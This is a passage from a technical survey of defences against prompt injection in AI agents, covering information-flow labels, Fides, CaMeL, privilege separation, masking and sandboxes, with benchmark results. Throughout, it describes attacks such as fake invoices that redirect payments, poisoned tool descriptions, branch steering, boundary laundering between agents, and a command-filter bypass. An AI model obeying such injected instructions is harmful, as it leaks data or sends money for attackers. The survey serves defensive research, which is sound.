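The idea is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* assigns a security class to every piece of data in a computer. The classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class at or above both. A value computed from several inputs takes the lowest class at or above all of theirs. A report that mixes public and secret figures is therefore secret, and a program may write it only to a file whose class is at least as high. Denning's main example was preventing leaks of secret data. In the same decade, Kenneth Biba reversed the rule to protect integrity, so that information from an unreliable source can't flow into anything more trusted.

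Agents need both rules. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the procedure in three steps: label all the data an agent takes in, carry the labels over to anything derived from it, and check the labels before each tool call. An *integrity label* marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality label* lists the people who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

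- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted;
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both, the readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

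so the harness won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply could have gone out automatically. Nobody in this example is attacking anyone, but the rule still prevents a leak.

Each tool has a policy that states which labels it accepts. A call to tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ may run only if

L(f) ⊑ P(f) and L(aᵢ) ⊑ P(aᵢ) for every i

Here L(f) is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, L(aᵢ) is the label of an argument, and P gives the limits in the tool's policy. The symbol ⊑ means "at least as trusted as, and no more secret than". Because the decision and the arguments have separate labels, a policy for sending messages can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. The agent can then send a colleague a summary of a web page when the user asks it to.

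### The invoice with labels

Suppose the firm's owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from a named supplier, and the invoice is in an email.

| Value | Source | Integrity label | What the payment tool accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Owner's request | Trusted | Trusted only |
| Supplier's name | Owner's request | Trusted | Trusted only |
| Amount | Email | Untrusted | Untrusted, up to a limit set by the owner |
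| Account number | Email | Untrusted | Trusted only, from the owner or the supplier register |

The call fails on the last row. The harness can block the call, show the owner the number and its source, or have the agent fetch the number from the supplier register instead. The rule doesn't depend on whether the number looks suspicious, so it also stops the false invoice that contains no hidden instruction. It will also stop a legitimate invoice from a new supplier until someone adds the supplier's account to the register.

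If the owner makes a vaguer request, such as "pay the invoice in my inbox", the agent has to take the supplier's name from the email before it can look up the account. Under the strict rule, the result is untrusted because an untrusted name selected it, so the harness would block a payment to a genuine account. The firm could make an exception for the register, since a stranger who controls the name can only choose among accounts that the firm has already checked. The exception would be less safe against a dishonest supplier already on the register.

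### Fides

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a system from Microsoft that applies these rules to the *planner*, the part of an agent that chooses the next tool call. It works as follows:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the fields of its results separately. One email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body.
2. If a field is less trusted than the current context, Fides stores its content in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
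3. The planner can use that name as an argument. Fides substitutes the content just before the tool runs, so the planner can forward an email without reading it.
4. If the task requires someone to read the content, the planner sends a question and the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
5. If the planner can't choose its next step without seeing a variable, it can open it. The whole context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls.
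6. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy.

For example, a user may ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner uses the separate model to check for a request and restricts its output to "yes" or "no". The planner then reads that output, which a policy can allow because one word is too short to contain an instruction. The separate model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, and Fides passes them directly to the calendar tool. A hostile email could still create a false calendar event, but its text never reaches the planner.

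Fides guarantees that no call runs if its labels violate the policy, whatever the attacker writes. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can observe, but doesn't rule out indirect flows. In an example from Denning's paper, a program sets b to 0 only if a is 0, so anyone who sees b can learn something about a, even though the program never copied a into b. Similarly, an outsider who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer something about the data it read. Preventing that would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

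The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a poisoned tool description. It covers an email that makes the separate model write a misleading summary only if the policy also requires the summary to be trusted.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted content in variables cut that to 21, and adding the policy checks cut it to zero. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes even with the checks, but the team inspected such cases by hand and concluded that they weren't real violations. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked, or a message that the policy allowed. Using only one style of attack matters less here than it would in testing a filter,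 because the policy check doesn't depend on the attack's wording.

The cost shows up in ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

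The paper's headline result is that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner. This compares the bottom two rows, where the planner averages about 42% and Fides about 50%. The unprotected agent averages 84%, so full protection lowered the average by 34 percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables more skilfully and raised Fides's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which Fides blocks on purpose.

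### Counting interruptions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions, while the unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without asking. They counted how many approvals each agent would need, assuming that an ordinary agent asks before every consequential call and one with information-flow control asks only when a call would break the policy.

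They also built Prudentia, an extension of Fides. Its planner has access to the labels and policies in advance and can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to accept a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

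| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8). Users may read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the study didn't measure this and assumed that users approve every legitimate call and reject every hostile one.

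On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But these tasks suit labels unusually well, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do either without reading what strangers had written.

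### Agent-Sentry

With Fides, someone has to write the labels and policies in advance. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, take a different approach and learn what is normal from recordings of an agent's earlier runs. For every argument of every tool call, the system records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted tool or untrusted content. It then applies up to three checks:

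1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is part of an attack. It considers the order of the tool calls and the sources of the arguments, and doesn't interpret the text itself. It allows calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those that score 0.66 or more.
2. For calls in between, ordinary code checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source this time.
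3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's request.

In one of the test cases, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A plain list of approved addresses must either include it and let the attack through or omit it and block legitimate requests. Agent-Sentry considers the source of the address as well as the address itself, so it can treat it differently depending on whether the user typed it or it came from a tool result.

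Sequeira and colleagues built their own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents. On it, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions went to the model judge, so the checks added an average of 0.07 seconds per run. The results were less impressive on runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another agent benchmark:

| Version and test | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
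|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Hand-designed rules, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Hand-designed rules, tested on the runs used to fit them | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract reports the bottom row. Sequeira and colleagues defend that set-up as a fair comparison with rival systems, whose hand-written policies also draw on the whole benchmark, but the upper rows better indicate how Agent-Sentry would handle unfamiliar tasks. The learned classifier did worst partly because these benchmarks supplied only 126 legitimate runs, far fewer than a company with a busy agent would have. The benchmarks also contain requests, such as "pay the bill", that leave every sensitive detail to a file or email. These requests look much like attacks when judged only by where those details came from.

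Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to label where each argument came from. It checks these labels, for example by searching earlier emails for a value labelled as coming from the user, but a manipulated model could still produce false labels that pass the checks. The experiments also replayed recorded attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the defence.

Another limit, which Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge, is that a fake invoice may get through if it looks just like a real one. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the file contains a new account number, the call goes to the model judge. The judge allows a number that appears in the bill's ordinary content and blocks one from a passage that contains instructions. The payment policy in the invoice table above would stop the fake invoice, because that policy never accepts an account number from an email.

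### AGATE

A document can also contain a false claim of permission. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks who authorised an action separately from where its data came from. Authority can come only from rules the agent's operator sets outside the conversation, or from an approval event that the harness records. Tool descriptions, skills, returned content and messages from other agents can't authorise anything. If an email agent tells a payment agent that the owner has approved an invoice, AGATE looks for a recorded approval and ignores the claim.

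In AGATE, each approval applies to one session and to the exact arguments the person saw, so changing an account number afterward would require a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To track data, AGATE records short fragments of what the agent reads and searches for them in outgoing calls. Neither the approval check nor the search uses a language model.

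In one test, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had given permanent permission for refunds. With no tools approved in advance, AGATE denied the refund call for lack of authorisation. But this protection depends on how many tools the operator approves in advance. Across twelve business scenarios, AGATE issued 11 denials for lack of authorisation when no tools were approved in advance and 5 when 22 were. If a firm approves its payment tool for every use, only the data check remains to stop a fraudulent payment.

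The data check can be bypassed, and it can also block legitimate work. In a simulated mailbox task, AGATE denied a deletion request, but the agent changed the request's details and AGATE allowed the new version. In a separate test of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, 6 triggered at least one denial, most often because the agent was legitimately reusing text from a file. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completed or run a controlled comparison of attack success with and without AGATE. The study shows that such checks can run in real harnesses, but not how much protection they provide.

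### When one item taints everything

Because a model reads its whole context as one sequence, nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so one untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. If one item in 20 is untrusted, an agent that reads 50 items has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of avoiding untrusted content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result *label explosion*, in which every value carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

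Fides postpones the problem by keeping untrusted content in variables, but the problem returns whenever the planner has to open one. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of Fides in the company's Agent Framework. According to the announcement, once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text.

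Siddiqui and colleagues proposed another method in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds a smaller set of messages that leads the model to nearly the same response, then regenerates the response from that set alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels. An untrusted message outside the set could still have affected which messages the method selected, but its text can't reach the final response directly.

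*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares Fides with a rival tracker, NeuroTaint, and suggests that both over-tainting and missed influence are common. Fides raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted content had not affected the action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases where the content influenced the action indirectly, through the agent's choice of steps. On the same cases, NeuroTaint raised 1 false alarm and missed 3 cases of indirect influence. However, NeuroTaint's developers designed the comparison, and in another group of 14 cases, where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 while Fides wrongly flagged 9.

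### Labels that disappear

The rule for derived values also covers summaries and saved memories, but the harness has to apply it wherever text gets copied, shortened or saved. For example, an agent might copy an account number from an email into a company document. If the harness treats every company document as trusted, it will treat the number as trusted when the agent reads it again.

In Fides's formal model, anything a tool writes takes on the labels of all the call's inputs, so the copied number would stay untrusted. AgentDojo's tasks don't carry over between sessions, so the experiments don't measure how well this works over weeks of real use. Microsoft is also considering whether labels could weaken when the harness compacts a long conversation. That would reduce over-tainting, but a summary can still contain a stranger's false claim.

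AGATE can lose track of data when the agent rewrites or translates it, because the fragments no longer match. To protect memory, AGATE saves proposed changes to certain files as drafts until the operator approves them. This covers ordinary edits, but an agent could make the same change through a shell command that AGATE doesn't monitor.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a way to check for secret data that has been reworded. Before an agent sends text to an unknown recipient, a checker receives the text and every private record that might have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies.

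### Deciding when to accept an untrusted value

To be useful, agents sometimes have to act on outside information, such as when they add a new supplier's account number to the register. *Endorsement* means treating a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The equivalent for secrets is *declassification*, which permits a specific release of confidential data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that labels can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic ways to relax them.

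Prudentia leaves endorsement to the user. A user who endorses an email for its to-do list also endorses every other sentence in it, including any hidden ones. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the approval prompt should display the data's origin and labels, but they leave its design to future work. A narrower question, such as whether to use one account number for one payment, would be easier to answer correctly. For secrets, they require the user to approve each call individually, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation for blanket permission.

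Fides can also accept an answer because of its form. A choice among n options carries at most

log₂ n bits

of information, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and three for a choice among eight. That is too little to smuggle in an instruction. But if the question is whether an invoice is genuine, one bit is all a thief needs. The policy therefore has to take account of what the answer will decide, as well as how short it is.

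Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run an untrusted document through an injection detector and upgrade its label if the detector finds nothing. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

Attackers could also try to trick an agent into endorsing their text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a formal programming language, has a rule that keeps the result untrusted if untrusted data led the program to the endorsement step. This prevents a hostile email from causing the agent to accept that email's text as trusted.

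### Wrong labels and false statements from trusted sources

Every later check depends on the first label. In the experimental version of Fides that Microsoft released in May 2026, any tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, because a forgotten label would block something unnecessarily rather than leave a gap that nobody notices.

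Broad labels can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server has an optional feature that labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a sensible starting point, but an employee might paste a customer's email into a private repository, and the agent would treat it as trusted. Microsoft suggests that harnesses could infer labels for other tools from MCP servers' annotations, such as whether a tool interacts with the outside world. But the server's publisher writes those annotations, so a hostile publisher could provide false ones.

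Even a correct label shows only where a value came from. If a clerk updated the supplier register last month after receiving a fraudulent email, the thief's account number is now in a trusted source, and the payment will pass every check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. Provenance records can establish that a value influenced a decision without establishing that it supports the decision. Changes to the register are therefore as sensitive as the payments themselves.

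## Separating the power to read from the power to act

Labels let ordinary code stop a bad tool call, but a model that has read a hostile email can still keep proposing bad calls. *Privilege separation* divides the agent into a part that reads untrusted content but can't act, and a part that acts without ever reading that content. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 2003 design for operating systems. In that design, a trusted process kept the sensitive powers, and the processes that dealt with outsiders had to go through it to use them.

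### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023) applied the idea to language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model, the *planner*, takes the user's requests and can call tools. A second model, the *reader*, handles untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them but gives the planner only the names of variables, never their contents.

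Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the reader and stores the reader's summary as VAR2.
3. The planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

A hostile instruction in the email reaches only the model that reads it, which can't send or delete anything. That model might still return a false summary, or one with a link or image whose address carries private data to an attacker's server. Willison therefore advises allowing links and images only from approved sites. The pattern treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it doesn't help if someone persuades the user to paste hostile text into the chat. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants much harder to build and less pleasant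 to use.

A team that included two of AgentDojo's developers later found a more serious gap. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner has the reader look up the address, but hostile text in the notes tricks the reader into returning the attacker's address. The planner never reads the hostile text, but it still sends the document to the attacker.

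### How CaMeL works

The team's solution was CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in five steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, before any part of the system has read outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
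3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, it calls the reader, which has to answer in a format that the program specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, which other values it depends on and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

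For the small firm's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = find_email(sender="the supplier")
amount = reader("What is the total?", email)
account = reader("Which account should we pay?", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

Let s be the system prompt, u the user's request, d the tool descriptions and oᵢ the i-th observation. The planner produces a program

p = P(s, u, d)

and the t-th tool call is

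aₜ = p(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

The email is one of the observations. It can change the values that flow through p and affect which branch runs if p has branches, but it can't change p. This property is called *control-flow integrity*. An instruction in the email to forward the owner's whole inbox has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything.

The program can still pay the wrong account. When it needs an account number, the reader extracts the thief's number from the invoice, and the program's last line sends the payment there. Only the policy check can stop that payment, by refusing any account number that depends on an email. So CaMeL needs the same kind of label rules as Fides, and someone has to write and maintain them.

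### What CaMeL costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and that 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. For CaMeL, the paper uses published results that the team couldn't fully reproduce, in which the agent completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. During attacks, the two agents completed about the same share of tasks, 50.0% without CaMeL and 54.5% with it, so CaMeL reduces task completion mainly when there is no attack.

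Other tests found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo's original 97 tasks and 629 security cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. *MetaPermit* (2026) suggests that results vary partly because CaMeL works only if the model reliably writes a program that the interpreter can parse, and some models don't.

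The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests ran without policies, which would have blocked more calls.

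*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that some injections succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper also reports that its own system, Randori, achieved near-perfect security without this loss, though Randori's developers ran the comparison.

### The attacks that remain

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. One was a scoring error, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent quotes certain hotel reviews word for word. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside their threat model because the user had chosen to have the agent follow those instructions. An owner who writes "pay the invoice in my inbox" is making a similar request.

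A planner can also undo the separation by itself. In the reruns without policies, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that turned each instruction in the file into a call to the matching tool, so two attacks succeeded. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it let whoever had written the file choose which tools to call.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

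The main objection to CaMeL is that an agent can't plan open-ended work in advance, because the steps depend on what it finds. For example, it can't plan how to fix a bug before reading the bug report. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that in most of the tasks CaMeL failed, a tool's result showed the need for a step that the program didn't include. Researchers have responded in several ways, each with a different tradeoff.

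*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The program is still fixed, and the planner writes it without seeing the screen. Much of what might appear there is predictable, such as a cookie notice or a login page, so the program checks for each possibility and specifies what to do in each case. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of their steps never ran. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches.

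On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, this agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models without the restriction. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helped them. But more branches also give an attacker more options. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack they call *branch steering*, in which deceptive content on the screen makes the reader misreport what is there, so the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. For instance, the agent may click on an advertisement it has mistaken for a cookie notice. Policies are little help, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could allow or forbid. Foerster and colleagues tested two kinds of cross-check and expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic.

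### Passing only numbers and choices

Jacob and colleagues let the planner react to untrusted content, but only through answers too limited to contain an instruction. The reader may return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. Ordinary software rejects anything else.

The team built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the reader gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives the median scores. In the calendar agent, the reader turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, the reader turns the bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers.

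| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

No attack succeeded against the defended agents. The first two performed as well as without the defense, because their tasks need only a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent performed worse, because a bug report explains a problem in words and much of that explanation can't cross the boundary. The developer also has to design the permitted answers for each kind of task, which took considerable trial and error for the bug-fixing agent.

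The approach doesn't protect against false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their threat model. Because the boundary lets numbers through, the thief's account number would cross it as easily as the supplier's.

### Hiding parts of a web page

A web agent has to see a page to use it, but a page mixes the site's own buttons and menus with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the strangers' text with placeholders such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page. The agent can then work step by step as usual. If it needs information from a hidden comment, it asks the reader a question and receives a number, a date, a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list.

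The team tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites it had built. Half the tasks required information from hidden text. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the page had less clutter. In a separate test, none of the strengthened attacks from the WASP benchmark succeeded.

On a real copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the agents couldn't complete tasks that required free text, such as explaining what feature a user had requested. They recovered all their lost performance when the reader could return text that the user had approved, but this leaves the filtering to the user.

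The guarantee depends on labels that correctly mark every piece of untrusted content. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand, using only 15 to 30 rules for each. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer labels from each page's structure, with all text removed so that nobody could attack the labelling. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. Each miss would expose the agent to text that a stranger can write.

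A wrong but permitted answer can also make the agent choose the wrong item, such as the attacker's code repository instead of the one the user meant. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

### Reading first and losing powers afterwards

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, reject a strict separation between reading and acting. Their system, ELBA, lets an agent read untrusted content and then choose its next action, but limits its powers to those allowed for the least trusted source it has read. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can reject many forbidden operations before a program runs. Further checks apply while the program runs.

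In tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models from 2026, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when policies were on. Neither system let any of the 105 standard attacks through, even with policies off, which suggests that those attacks are now too weak to test the architecture on current models.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read the attacker's text followed it. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 attacks failed on every model. But the policies also blocked legitimate actions, so agents completed fewer tasks under attack. On Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the number fell from 557 to 312 of 735. ELBA lets an agent keep working after it reads untrusted text, but it can't make every useful action safe.

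### CaMeL for teams of agents

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with CaMeL. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. The user asks the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contains a hostile instruction.

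The first two agents handle the database text as data and never show it to their planners. The coordinator's program then inserts the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator's requests as the user's words, so its planner trusts the hostile instruction and sends the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it is possible in any such team that has at least one untrusted tool and whose agents can pass tool results to one another in the ordinary way.

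The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request between agents into an instruction and its accompanying data. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. The data keeps its record of sources when it moves to the next agent.

The team tested both versions, without policies, on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. There were 949 attack cases for each of five models.

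| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual copies of CaMeL involved boundary laundering. The extension lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by an average of only 3.2 percentage points more than ordinary CaMeL did. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without help, so the results for the strongest models provide little evidence of what the architecture adds.

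The proof of security also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current interpreter misses some indirect flows, like the one in Denning's example, so a value that depends on hostile data can keep its trusted label. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL, and it covers only teams of agents arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one parent.

### What each design trusts

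Each guarantee depends on text that the design assumes no attacker has written. The table shows what the planner, or the agent that acts, reads directly, and what else must be true for the guarantee to hold.

| Design | What the acting model reads directly | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's two models | The user's messages and the developer's instructions | The controller never passes it the reader's free text |
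| CaMeL | The request, system prompt and tool descriptions | The policies are right and the interpreter tracks every dependency |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same, plus instructions from parent agents | The same, and the agents form a tree |
| Jacob and colleagues' restricted answers | The request, plus product pages or the project's existing code in the tests | The permitted answers can't contain an instruction |
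| Nikolić and colleagues' masking | The request and everything the site's owner controls | The site's owner is honest and the labels are complete |

Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent hides customer reviews from its planner but shows it the rest of the product page, which on many marketplaces comes from an outside seller. Their bug-fixing agent treats the bug report as hostile but trusts the project's code, and therefore anyone who can add a file to the project.

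CaMeL's trusted base also includes tool descriptions, and it depends on them more than an ordinary agent does. An ordinary agent can call a tool and read the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full account of the output to each tool's description.

In CaMeL's terms, a poisoned description changes d, and p = P(s, u, d) changes with it. The interpreter would then run a program that an attacker helped to write. If the description led the planner to put a particular account number into the program, the number might even pass the policy check, because it would appear to come from the planner and not from an email. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of attack. The designs in the table aren't the only ones with this limit. Kariyappa and colleagues also assume, for their screening system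 PIPES, that the attacker can't alter the user's request, the agent's instructions or its tools.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) addresses this gap with Tool-Guard, which isolates part of the planning to protect against poisoned tool descriptions. The paper reports that Tool-Guard protects much better than two earlier defences and uses about 1.4 times the usual number of tokens. Pinning and signing descriptions would also help, though both methods have limits.

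Skills and memory fit none of these designs well. If the harness gives a skill to the planner, the skill's author can write the plan. If the harness gives it only to the reader, the planner can't follow its steps, and the skill is useless. Memory presents the same choice. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against carrying an agent's conversation history into later requests, because it may contain text derived from untrusted data. A harness that loads saved memories into the system prompt, as Hermes does, would give that text to the planner.

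### Permissions for a single task

Simpler defences limit what the agent can do without splitting it into parts. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks each tool call against rules for the current task. The rules can limit which tools the agent calls and what arguments it passes to them. An agent that summarises an inbox might have permission to read email but not send it, while one that pays invoices could pay only registered suppliers, up to a set amount. A developer can write the rules, or a model can generate them from the user's request.

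*SecureClaw* reports results for Progent on the same AgentDojo cases. Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against it, compared with none against CaMeL. An agent under Progent still reads hostile text and can do anything the rules allow. Like fixed plans, the rules are hard to write before anyone knows what the task will involve. If a model writes them, a poisoned tool description may influence the rules as well as the agent.

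### Sandboxes and network limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network access, so they hold even if an attacker fully controls the model. Sandboxes suit coding agents, which often need only one project folder and a few known servers.

These limits are coarse, however. A sandbox can block a folder, but it can't detect when one customer's data is going into another customer's file. Network limits have to be strict, as Willison's advice on links and images shows, because displaying an image from an attacker's server is enough to send data there. Even then, the agent can pay the false invoice without a forbidden connection, because the payment goes through the firm's own bank.

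Many coding agents also compare each command with a list of rules before running it. Zhou and colleagues consider this approach brittle. In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code check only the first part of a combined command against its list of forbidden commands, so the rest could bypass it. An agent that can run programs may also use one to read a forbidden file, because rules about commands don't apply inside the program. A sandbox around the whole process would catch both kinds of bypass.

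The natural way to restrict an agent in a web browser is by website. Nikolić and colleagues describe the design Google announced for Chrome in December 2025, which limits the agent to sites relevant to the user's task and hides embedded content from unrelated sites from the agent. A separate model that never sees web content reviews each action, so the design combines network limits with a version of the two-model pattern.

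### The Rule of Two

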